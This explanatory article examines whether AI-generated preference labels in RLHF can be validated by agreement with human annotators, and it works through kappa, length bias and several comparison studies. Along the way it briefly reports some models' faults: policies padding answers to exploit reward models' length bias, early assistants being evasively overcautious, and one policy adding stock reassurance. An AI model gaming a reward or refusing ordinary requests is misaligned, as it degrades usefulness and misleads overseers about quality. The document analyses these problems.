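# Agreement with human labels as the test of AI feedback, and its circularity

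## AI feedback, human labels and the problem of comparing them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their responses. Developers pay annotators to compare responses and adjust the model toward the ones the annotators choose. Since 2022 developers have also used AI models to make these comparisons, a practice known as AI feedback, partly because human annotators have biases. Yet the usual way to check an AI labeler (the model that supplies the judgements) is to count how often its labels match the annotators'. If the annotators are biased, it is unclear what a high rate of agreement shows.

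### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and it produces two responses. Response A says in one sentence to boil the egg for six minutes, starting in boiling water, and then move it straight into cold water. Response B spends four paragraphs on freshness, altitude and salt, and recommends eleven minutes, which gives a hard yolk. An annotator reads both and picks one, and that choice is a preference label. An RLHF project typically collects tens of thousands of these labels.

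Developers then train a reward model on the labels. It gives any response a numerical score, r, and the standard way to tie scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If annotators tended to pick longer answers, the reward model will tend to score long answers highly, and the policy will drift toward length. Annotators don't read the new responses during this step, so they won't catch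 the drift.

In AI feedback, a language model does the labeling instead of a person, and the rest of the training pipeline can stay the same. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the instructions and both responses, and measured the probability that it would answer "1" or "2". Because language models tend to favor one position, they repeated the question with the responses in reverse order and averaged the results. The model can also judge responses against written rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had the AI labeler pick whichever response better fit a written principle. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI asked a model narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a refusal contained a short apology, and added the weighted answers to the reward.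 People still write the principles and questions, but they no longer judge each response against them.

### Agreement, kappa and win rate

The simplest way to compare an AI labeler with a human reference is the agreement rate, the share of items on which they give the same label. It doesn't account for the AI labeler's confidence. When an AI labeler puts 60 percent on A and 40 percent on B, Lee and colleagues round this to a vote for A, so a narrow preference that differs from the human label lowers the rate as much as a confident one.

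Raw agreement also depends on how common each label is. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through several sets of 100 items that show the trouble. Here is one of them, with labels from a harm-screening task put in place of their generic "yes" and "no":

| | AI labeler: acceptable | AI labeler: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: acceptable** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
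| **Annotator: harmful** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two labelers agree on 85 of 100 responses. But the AI labeler found only five of the ten responses that the annotator marked harmful. A labeler that marked every response acceptable would have agreed with the annotator on 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement Pe that the two labelers would reach by luck if each kept its own base rates and assigned labels at random:

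κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

In the table, the agreement expected by chance is 0.90 × 0.85 for "acceptable" plus 0.10 × 0.15 for "harmful", or 0.78. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labeler that marks everything acceptable gets exactly 0. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare this table with a second one, whose cells are 40, 9, 6 and 45. Agreement is again 85 percent, but the two labels are about equally common and kappa is 0.70. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction when there are more than two labelers or some labels are missing.

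When pairs are shown in random order, each side wins about half the time, so Pe is close to 0.5 and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 66 percent on such pairs therefore gives a kappa of 0.32, the same as in the harm table. That rate is realistic for people, since *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the same rate between annotators in AlpacaFarm, a research dataset of preference labels.

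Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, and swapping the two labelers leaves it unchanged. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that statisticians speak of "validity" when they compare a rater with a gold standard and of "reliability" when they compare two raters without one. The arithmetic can be the same for both. Whether a kappa of 0.70 measures correctness therefore depends on what one already believes about the reference labels.

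Win rate compares finished models. Raters see two models' responses to the same prompt and choose one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so 50 percent means that raters like the two equally. The raters may be people or a language model, which is then called an LLM judge. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat models, uses an LLM judge to compute win rates against a fixed reference model and counts identical outputs as half a win for each model.

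### Random error and shared bias

The reasons annotators make mistakes affect what a comparison with their labels can show. Some mistakes are random, such as when an annotator is tired or clicks the wrong button. Taking a majority vote reduces the effect of random mistakes, and adding annotators reduces it further. If each annotator independently gets a pair like the two egg answers wrong 30 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 22 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 16 percent of the time.

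Now suppose the long answer looks so thorough that each annotator wrongly picks it 60 percent of the time. The majority of three is wrong in 65 percent of cases and the majority of five in 68 percent. This is shared bias, a mistake that people tend to make in the same direction. Pooling strengthens it here, so the pooled label is wrong more often than a single vote, even though it looks more reliable.

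A preference for longer responses is a good example because it appears in real preference data. For AlpacaEval, four people labeled each of about 650 pairs, and one person's choice matched the majority of the other three 65.7 percent of the time. A rule that always picks the longer response matched such a majority 62.2 percent of the time. AlpacaEval's developers suspected that the annotators were biased, and advised users to avoid automatic evaluators that choose the longer output at least 70 percent of the time.

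Expertise does not seem to remove the preference for longer text. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that a language model had written to different levels of quality. The better piece was nearly always the longer one. For 300 of these comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker piece to make it the longer of the two, and 12 of the lawyers judged again. Preference for the better piece fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. Some of that fall may be justified, since a longer memo can cover more points, and Yang and colleagues decline to call the whole effect a bias. Most evidence about length is open to the same doubt.

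Even a small length skew in the labels can matter, because training can enlarge it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length difference between chosen and rejected responses as consistent but modest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that reward models learn to treat length as a proxy for quality and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew in the labels.

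Random and systematic error are not always separate in real annotation. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators who gave inconsistent answers in two datasets of human ratings also leaned in a particular direction. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If their inconsistency had been pure noise, removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged.

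Pooling human labels can make an AI labeler's judgement look better than people's, because the AI often agrees with the pooled label more than individual people agree with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, a 2026 study of bias in language models, reports this pattern for an LLM judge and attributes it to comparing the judge with an average of three ratings, which smooths out individual noise, but comparing people with one another using single ratings. AlpacaEval avoids the mismatch by scoring a single person and a machine in the same way.

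### The circularity problem

Suppose a developer adopts AI feedback because human annotators favor long answers, then checks the new AI labeler against 100 pairs of answers that annotators have already labeled. The pooled human label is wrong on 20 of these pairs, each time because the annotators preferred the longer answer. A labeler that is right on every pair will agree with the human labels on only 80 percent of them, while one with exactly the annotators' bias will agree on 100 percent.

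High agreement with annotators' labels cannot by itself show that an AI labeler is free of the annotators' bias. Lower agreement does not show it either, because a labeler that agrees on 80 of 100 pairs may have made 20 mistakes of its own on pairs the annotators got right. Settling the question requires knowing which side was right where the two disagree, which the agreement rate does not show.

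Win rates have the same weakness. If the people who compare the finished models also like long answers, a model that learned to pad its answers will win more often.

Feng and colleagues object that benchmarks for LLM judges treat human labels as the truth, even though people disagree, miss errors in long answers and favor answers that confirm their false beliefs. Adding annotators can help with the disagreement but does much less to correct a false belief that most of them share. Yang and colleagues make a more general argument about expert grading. They argue that each method of judging quality also defines quality, so it can't be the standard for comparing itself with other methods. They avoided this problem by building the quality differences into the texts beforehand.

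The field's vocabulary can make this problem hard to see. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human labels as clean data and AI labels as biased data, so "bias" means departure from human preference. That definition works if human preference is the target. But it sets the annotators' bias at zero, so nobody using it could find that an AI labeler was less biased than the annotators.

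### Cheaper, less noisy or less biased

People who recommend AI feedback may be making any of three claims: that AI labels cost less, that they are less noisy, or that they are less biased. Figures from AlpacaEval, which date from the time of GPT-4, keep the three apart:

| Labeler | Price per 1,000 examples | Variance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 evaluator | $13.60 | 14.6 | 28.4 |
| Paid annotators | $300 | 34.3 | 0 |
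| Always the longer response | $0 | 0 | 37.8 |

Variance here is the percentage of cases in which a single label differs from the labeler's own most common answer. Bias is the percentage in which that most common answer differs from the human annotators' most common answer, so the human figure is zero "by definition", as the documentation says. By these numbers GPT-4 was far cheaper than people and much more consistent, but the last column doesn't show whether it was less biased in the ordinary sense. Low price and consistency don't show that a labeler judges well either, because the cheapest and most consistent labeler in the table, in the bottom row, does not read the answers.

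Cost is the most common argument for AI feedback and the easiest to support. Lee and colleagues present AI feedback as a solution to the expense of human labels and estimate that it costs less than a tenth as much. The gap has since widened. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more and an AI label at under one cent. Agreement with annotators is a sensible test for this claim, and not a circular one, because a developer who wants the annotators' judgements for less money should check that the substitute gives the same judgements, biases included.

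Testing a claim about noise in the AI labels requires even less input from human annotators. Researchers can give the AI labeler the same pair of responses several times, or swap their order, and check whether the label changes.

The circularity objection applies to the claim that AI labels are less biased than human ones. Some developers cite annotators' tendencies as a reason for change. Mu and colleagues report that some annotators, when ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid evasive answers, which their crowdworkers had rewarded, but their other motives (less human labor, more transparency, faster changes of objective) don't depend on annotators being biased. Lambert's rule of thumb is the opposite of the claim, since it holds that human preference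 data is noisy but low in bias, while AI preference data is clean but high in bias. This is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and he says the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

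## Studies that compare AI labels with human labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues ran an early and influential comparison of AI and human labels on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Their AI labeler, Google's PaLM 2, is long out of date, but the study's design is still common.

### Matching annotators as both target and test

Lee and colleagues call their measure AI labeler alignment:

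alignment = (1/D) × Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ Pᵢⱼ = hᵢ]

Here D is the number of pairs, Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the AI labeler gives to response j in pair i, and hᵢ is the response that the annotator preferred. The bracket counts as 1 when the AI labeler's more probable choice is also the annotator's, and as 0 otherwise, so the result is an ordinary agreement rate. The researchers calculated it on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, which they sampled from existing human preference data. They tried ten or eleven prompts on each task:

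| Task | Basic prompt | Best prompt | What the best prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% | 78.0% | Detailed instructions and written reasoning |
| Helpfulness | 67.8% | 69.1% | Written reasoning |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 72.1% | Two worked examples |

If each side wins about half the time, the best scores correspond to kappas of roughly 0.56, 0.38 and 0.44.

Larger models agreed with the human annotators more often. On summaries, the smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with them 62.7 percent of the time, the middle one 73.8 percent and the largest 78.0 percent. Some of that gain probably comes from making fewer plain mistakes. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the smallest model chose the same position again, and therefore the other summary, in 56 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for the largest. Choosing by position is wrong by any standard,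 so higher agreement can be a sign of real improvement, at least among weak labelers.

To show that 78 percent was a good score, Lee and colleagues cited an earlier estimate that people agreed with each other on 73 to 77 percent of pairs in the same summary dataset. But they had kept only the pairs on which the annotator was highly confident (ratings of 1, 2, 8 or 9). The human estimate covers the whole dataset, including close calls, and people would presumably agree more often on the clear pairs too. The two dialogue tasks had no such filter, which may be one reason their scores are lower.

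The choice of prompts matters more for the question of bias. Lee and colleagues tried to maximize agreement with annotators, and they used the best-scoring prompt on each task to label the training data. If a prompt had stopped the AI labeler from sharing one of the annotators' biases, that prompt would have scored lower on the affected pairs, and the researchers would have been more likely to discard it. Because they used agreement both to choose the prompts and to evaluate the AI labeler, the final score can't show whether the labeler improved on the annotators.

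The researchers also picked the best prompt using the same pairs they scored the prompts on, which inflates the winning score a little. With samples of this size, the standard error of each score is about 0.7 or 0.8 points, so chance could explain part of the gain over the basic prompt, though not the overall level of agreement.

One follow-up result from Lee and colleagues is a reason for caution about small differences in agreement. The basic prompt's labels matched annotators' labels 76.1 percent of the time, against 78.0 percent for the best prompt. Yet the reward model trained on the basic prompt's labels was better at predicting people's choices on new pairs, with 77.9 percent accuracy against 74.2 percent. People who compared the two resulting summarizers still preferred the one trained with the best prompt's labels. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy may not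 reflect how useful it is in training.

### Noise, ties and easy pairs

An AI labeler can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other and still differ from human labelers in other ways. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models in place of crowdworkers so that researchers could develop training methods cheaply. Its 13 simulated annotators used different combinations of model and prompt. As a pool, they agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65 percent of pairs, compared with 66 percent for a crowdworker left out of the vote. A simulated annotator using one GPT-4 prompt reached 68 percent.

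That comparison is fair because the person and the models were scored against the same kind of reference label. But to get the reference labels, Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who matched the researchers' own labels more than 70 percent of the time, so agreement with these crowdworkers is partly agreement with the researchers.

In training with human labels, optimizing harder against the reward model first improved the policy and then made it worse, a problem known as over-optimization. The decline did not appear with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4 was too consistent. Its labels differed from its own majority choice about 10 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people. To reproduce the human pattern, Dubois and colleagues used the whole pool of 13 labelers and flipped a random quarter of the labels. This cuts a 65 percent rate of agreement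 with human labels to about 58 percent, so the labels that better reproduced the human training pattern matched human choices less often.

The more realistic, noisy simulated labels also produced a worse model. Crowdworkers preferred its responses to those of a fixed reference model 43 percent of the time, slightly less than the 44 percent before this training. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt raised the win rate to 50 percent, and human labels raised it to 55 percent. Copying people's random errors is useful for simulating an RLHF project, but a developer who only wants a good model has no reason to do it.

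An agreement rate can change substantially depending on which pairs are counted. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85 percent of comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, while the raters agreed with each other on 81 percent. Both of these much-cited figures exclude ties, which left 739 of 1,280 comparisons for the version of the GPT-4 judge that scored each response separately. With ties included, this version agreed with people 60 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time.

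GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 percent to nearly 100 percent as the two models being compared became less evenly matched. Almost any competent judge will therefore show high agreement with people on a test set with many lopsided pairs. In preference training, closely matched pairs are common because the two responses often come from the same model, as they did in AlpacaFarm's training data.

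### Giving people and models the same reference

Many claims that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other involve the mismatch described earlier. The model is compared with a pooled human label, while people are compared with each other's single ratings.

Suppose annotators each choose the better response on 80 percent of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them will agree on 68 percent of pairs. If an equally accurate AI labeler, whose mistakes are also independent, is compared with the majority vote of three annotators, it will agree with the majority on 74 percent of pairs, because the majority is right on about 90 percent. The AI labeler looks six points better than the humans, although it is equally accurate. A fourth annotator, compared with the same majority, would also score 74 percent.

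*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on real ratings from three software engineering tasks. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six rated each of 400 commit messages (the notes programmers write to explain a change), and nine rated each of 124 pieces of code for readability. For each task, the paper used the LLM judge that the original study had found best.

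They then built a matched human baseline. They set aside one rater, took the median of the other raters' scores as the reference label, and compared the rater with that median. After repeating this for every rater, they calculated a single Krippendorff's alpha from all the comparisons. Four of their nine results are below, all as alphas:

| Task | Human raters with each other | LLM judge with pooled label | Each human with the rest of the panel |
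|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries in Java: is the content adequate? | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Commit messages: what changed? | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why did it change? | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The judge scored below matched humans in all nine comparisons, although the shortfall was only 0.03 for the reasons in commit messages and was not statistically significant for readability. Comparing the first two columns, as studies often do, would instead put the judge above the humans in the last two rows.

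He and colleagues also tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two systems that combine several AI judges. They found no consistent gain over the judges from the original studies. The clearest exception was readability, where one of the combined systems, CodeVisionary, reached 0.52 against a matched human baseline of 0.40. The tasks were narrow and the panels small, so the results don't establish how AI judges compare with people on ordinary chatbot responses. They do show that the way researchers set up a comparison can make AI judges appear to outperform humans.

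Comparisons on disputed items are also biased against the human raters. On the code summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched human baseline was close to zero. The researchers had selected these summaries because the raters disagreed on them, which guarantees a low score for the raters. The model's scores played no part in the selection, so the gap doesn't show that the model is better than people at settling hard cases.

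He and colleagues checked for this by putting a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and measured the held-out rater's lead over those two. The held-out rater led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. An ordinary human rater therefore shows a larger "superhuman" advantage than the model does.

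Because each commit message had six raters, the researchers could use a cleaner control, in which three raters decided which messages counted as disputed and the other three supplied the scores. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of splitting the panel. On explaining the reason for a change, GPT-4 had appeared to lead by 0.24 on disputed messages. That lead fell to 0.06 against the matched baseline and to almost zero (0.03) with the split panel. A small lead of 0.07 remained when the researchers compared GPT-4 with individual raters one at a time.

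Another way to avoid the mismatch is to use single ratings throughout. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) did this for 54 LLM judges. The judges and three expert annotators compared 1,994 answers with a reference answer and graded each as wrong, partly right or right. The researchers first dropped judges whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the annotators' average, which left 36. Because a judge that always grades a little too harshly can still correlate highly with the annotators, they then calculated each remaining judge's kappa with each annotator, averaged the three values, and compared the result with the kappa between annotators, which was 0.801.

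By this measure, 23 judges were "human-like", meaning they fell within one standard deviation of the human average. Another four were "super-consistent" because they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers recalculated the human average for each judge, so GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while a smaller model, Bagel-34B, counted as super-consistent with 0.804. The standard deviation came from only three pairs of annotators.

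Han and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable or are ignoring subtleties that people notice. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. For example, GPT-5-chat's kappa was 0.720, compared with 0.811 for the older Llama 3 70B.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

None of these figures tells a developer how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labeled. For categorical labels it works as follows:

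1. Set aside one annotator. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the annotator set aside.
2. Count the items on which the model's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and the items on which the annotator's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the annotator's percentage, to reflect the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
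4. Use a statistical test to check whether the model's percentage is higher than the reduced human one.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Because of the margin, a model can pass while doing worse than the people it replaces. If an expert does at least as well as the model on 80 percent of items, and the model does at least as well as the expert on 65 percent, the model still passes, given enough items, because the margin lowers the threshold from 80 to 60 percent.

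Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the source of the 85 percent figure, even though GPT-4o matched the majority of expert annotators on 68 percent of items and pairs of experts agreed on 66 percent. This may be partly because each item had only about two expert labels, which makes the comparison noisy.

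The authors describe a model that passes their test as being as good as a human annotator or better, where "better" means closer to the other annotators. They prove that the ideal judge under their scoring always gives the annotators' majority label, or their mean when the labels are numbers. If all three annotators wrongly prefer the longer of two answers, the ideal judge picks the longer one too, and a model that picks the shorter one loses to each annotator on that item. On categorical tasks, the measure they propose for ranking judges also put the models in nearly the same order as agreement with the majority did, with an average rank correlation of 0.92.

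The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label every item. Preference datasets rarely meet that condition, because they usually spread the work over a large pool of annotators. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, replaced it with a resampling method:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and pick three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy of this panel, and in the copy replace one human label per item with the model's.
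3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed one.
4. Allow the mixed panel's disagreement, defined as one minus alpha, to be up to 10 percent higher. If the human alpha is 0.40, the mixed panel may fall to 0.34.
5. Repeat the whole process 300 times. The model passes if the mixed panel stays within the allowance in at least about 95 percent of the repeats.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and with the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging persuasion. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between model responses, the human alpha was only 0.28. Replacing a human label with one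 from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while using one from the small Llama 3.1 8B cut it to 0.12.

In 49 of the 71 passing cases, the model's label raised the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. The model can be a better choice if the annotators' mistakes are mostly random and their shared judgments are mostly correct. They could check this on one of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, because it contains images with known correct labels. People were right on 94 percent of these images. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

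Shared preferences affect ratings of chatbot responses, but they have little influence on whether a photograph is labeled as a cat or a truck. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

They also recommend using the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2, because even random labels can pass when people barely agree with each other. They warn that a model that passes for the whole pool of annotators may fail for part of it. On a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

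Passing either test justifies using the model in place of a typical annotator from the pool that supplied the labels, but it does not show that the model is less biased than that pool.

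## Studies that ask people which trained model they prefer

Developers use AI labels to train better models, so the other usual test of AI feedback is to compare the trained models. Researchers train one model on AI labels and another on human labels, give both the same prompts, and ask people which responses they prefer. An AI labeler can do well on this test even if it often disagrees with annotators, because raters may notice that its labels led to better responses. But the raters may share the annotators' biases, and their choices depend on their instructions.

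### Constitutional AI and the new instructions

Bai and colleagues designed Constitutional AI partly to fix the evasiveness of an earlier Anthropic model. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. To collect data on harm, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, and training then favored the other one. The resulting models were often evasive, and many early versions told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly blamed the decision to ask for the more harmful response, which taught the model what to avoid but gave it few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request.

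Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels on harm with AI labels. They first had a model answer provocative prompts, then criticize and rewrite its answers under a written principle. They fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers and had it generate two responses to each prompt. The AI labeler received the conversation, both responses and one of 16 principles chosen at random, such as a request for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Its probabilities for the two responses became the label, which therefore recorded how strongly it preferred one over the other.

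In one version, the labeler reasoned in writing before it chose. That pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. They trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so Constitutional AI tests AI labels only for harm.

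To compare the finished models, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations in which two models answered every turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, which covered 24 snapshots of the models at different stages of training. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two scores gives the expected win rate:

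probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Elo of A − Elo of B) / 400))

A 100-point lead means raters should prefer the leading policy 64 percent of the time. The policies trained with AI labels for harm scored significantly higher on harmlessness than the policy trained entirely on human labels. The version with written reasoning was slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful than the version without it.

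However, the raters in this comparison had new instructions. The earlier crowdworkers had judged harm alone, and Bai and colleagues say this probably produced a lot of data favoring evasive answers. This time they recruited raters through a different company and told them to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two equally harmless responses. The human-feedback policy still learned from the old labels, so raters judged it by a standard that its training labels did not reflect.

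The new instructions seem to have changed the results. The human-feedback policy's harmlessness score fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive and that raters were marking it down for this. But when they scored the same policy with a model that predicts the 0-to-4 harm ratings of earlier crowdworkers, they found that it became steadily less harmful during training. The second measure covers only 64 hand-picked prompts, and crowdworkers may use such a scale differently, but the two results suggest that the same training can seem to make a policy more or less harmless depending on what researchers ask people to judge.

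The preference for evasive answers is a good example of a bias in human labels that AI feedback helped to remove. Crowdworkers' choices did not reveal this bias, because they had rewarded evasiveness. The researchers judged evasiveness to be a fault and changed the standard for human raters to match. This was reasonable, because a model that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless and useless, but the raters' choices can't independently confirm the researchers' judgement.

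*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the choice of principles in Constitutional AI as extending the designers' own judgement. The new instructions to raters can be seen the same way. A win under those instructions is good evidence that the policy behaves as its designers wanted.

The comparison is weaker evidence that AI labels are better than human ones, because it lacked a third policy trained on new human labels made under the new instructions. The earlier Anthropic paper had proposed something similar, having crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the most harmful one. The policies also had different starting points. Reinforcement learning with AI labels began from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the human-feedback policy began from a plain pretrained model.

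Training too long on the AI labels also created a new fault, as Bai and colleagues found when their policy became too harsh or added stock reassurance to its answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and judged from reading the responses that this helped.

### Similar training with different labels

Lee and colleagues came closer to changing only the labels. They trained both policies from the same small version of PaLM 2, using reward models of the same size. Raters saw a prompt with responses from several policies and ranked them without ties. There were about 2,000 sets of responses, each with three raters. The baseline below is the model before reinforcement learning:

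| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, many responses were hard to rank because they were equally safe, so raters marked each one as harmful or harmless on its own. They judged 88 percent of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76 percent for human feedback and 64 percent for the baseline. The 12-point difference between AI and human feedback was significant.

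An LLM judge also had some influence on these results, because it helped choose which version of each policy the raters saw, including the policies trained on human feedback. For each policy, Lee and colleagues shortlisted four high-reward snapshots from training, then chose one by using a language model to estimate win rates over the baseline and by reading about a dozen examples.

Policies with equal win rates can also have different faults. When the researchers read the summaries, they saw that the human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

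Both kinds of feedback made summaries longer. The average was 164 characters with AI feedback and 161 with human feedback, compared with 132 for the baseline. To estimate how much this affected the raters, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted their choices from the ratio of the two lengths. They then used it to estimate the win rate for responses of equal length:

| Result | Measured | Adjusted for length |
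|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback over baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback over baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI over human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI feedback over baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human feedback over baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Harmless rate: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless rate: human feedback | 76% | 78% |

Adjusting for length removes more than half of the AI-feedback policy's lead over the baseline on summaries. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes the regression correctly captures how length affects preference. The correction was smaller in another comparison, where a human-feedback policy's win rate over the baseline fell 7 points instead of 12, from 74 to 67 percent. Some of what the adjustment removes may be real quality, since a longer summary can include more of the post.

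Both policies wrote summaries of about the same length, so length had little effect on the comparison between AI and human feedback. If the extra length was padding, the annotators and the AI labeler both encouraged it, and the raters rewarded both policies for it. A head-to-head result near 50 percent can't show a fault that both policies share.

### Why the AI-feedback policy seemed safer

The harmlessness result is puzzling because the AI labeler matched human labels on harm at most 72.1 percent of the time, yet raters found the policy trained on its labels safer than the one trained on the human labels.

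Arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose every pair has a right answer and the labelers make mistakes independently. If the AI labeler is right 94 percent of the time and the annotators 75 percent, they will agree on 72 percent of pairs. They will agree just as often if the two accuracies are swapped. The raters' verdict is consistent with the AI labels being more accurate, but it could have other explanations.

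The human labels were probably very noisy. They came from Anthropic's earlier project, whose researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of a sample of helpfulness and harm comparisons. Lee and colleagues' reward model, trained on the human harm labels, predicted new ones with 72.1 percent accuracy, and the AI labeler did equally well with just two worked examples in its prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels in the full Anthropic dataset are noisy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found signs of unusually high noise in that dataset, along with many pairs of very similar responses.

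It is less clear that noise could explain a 12-point gap in safety. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated one reward model's preferences as the truth, made a chosen share of the labels wrong, trained policies on the result, and used the same reward model to judge them. Even with 45 percent of labels wrong, the trained policy beat its starting point. Below 30 percent noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40 percent the drop could be 20 to 30 points. Cleaner labels would therefore help most if the human labels were very noisy.

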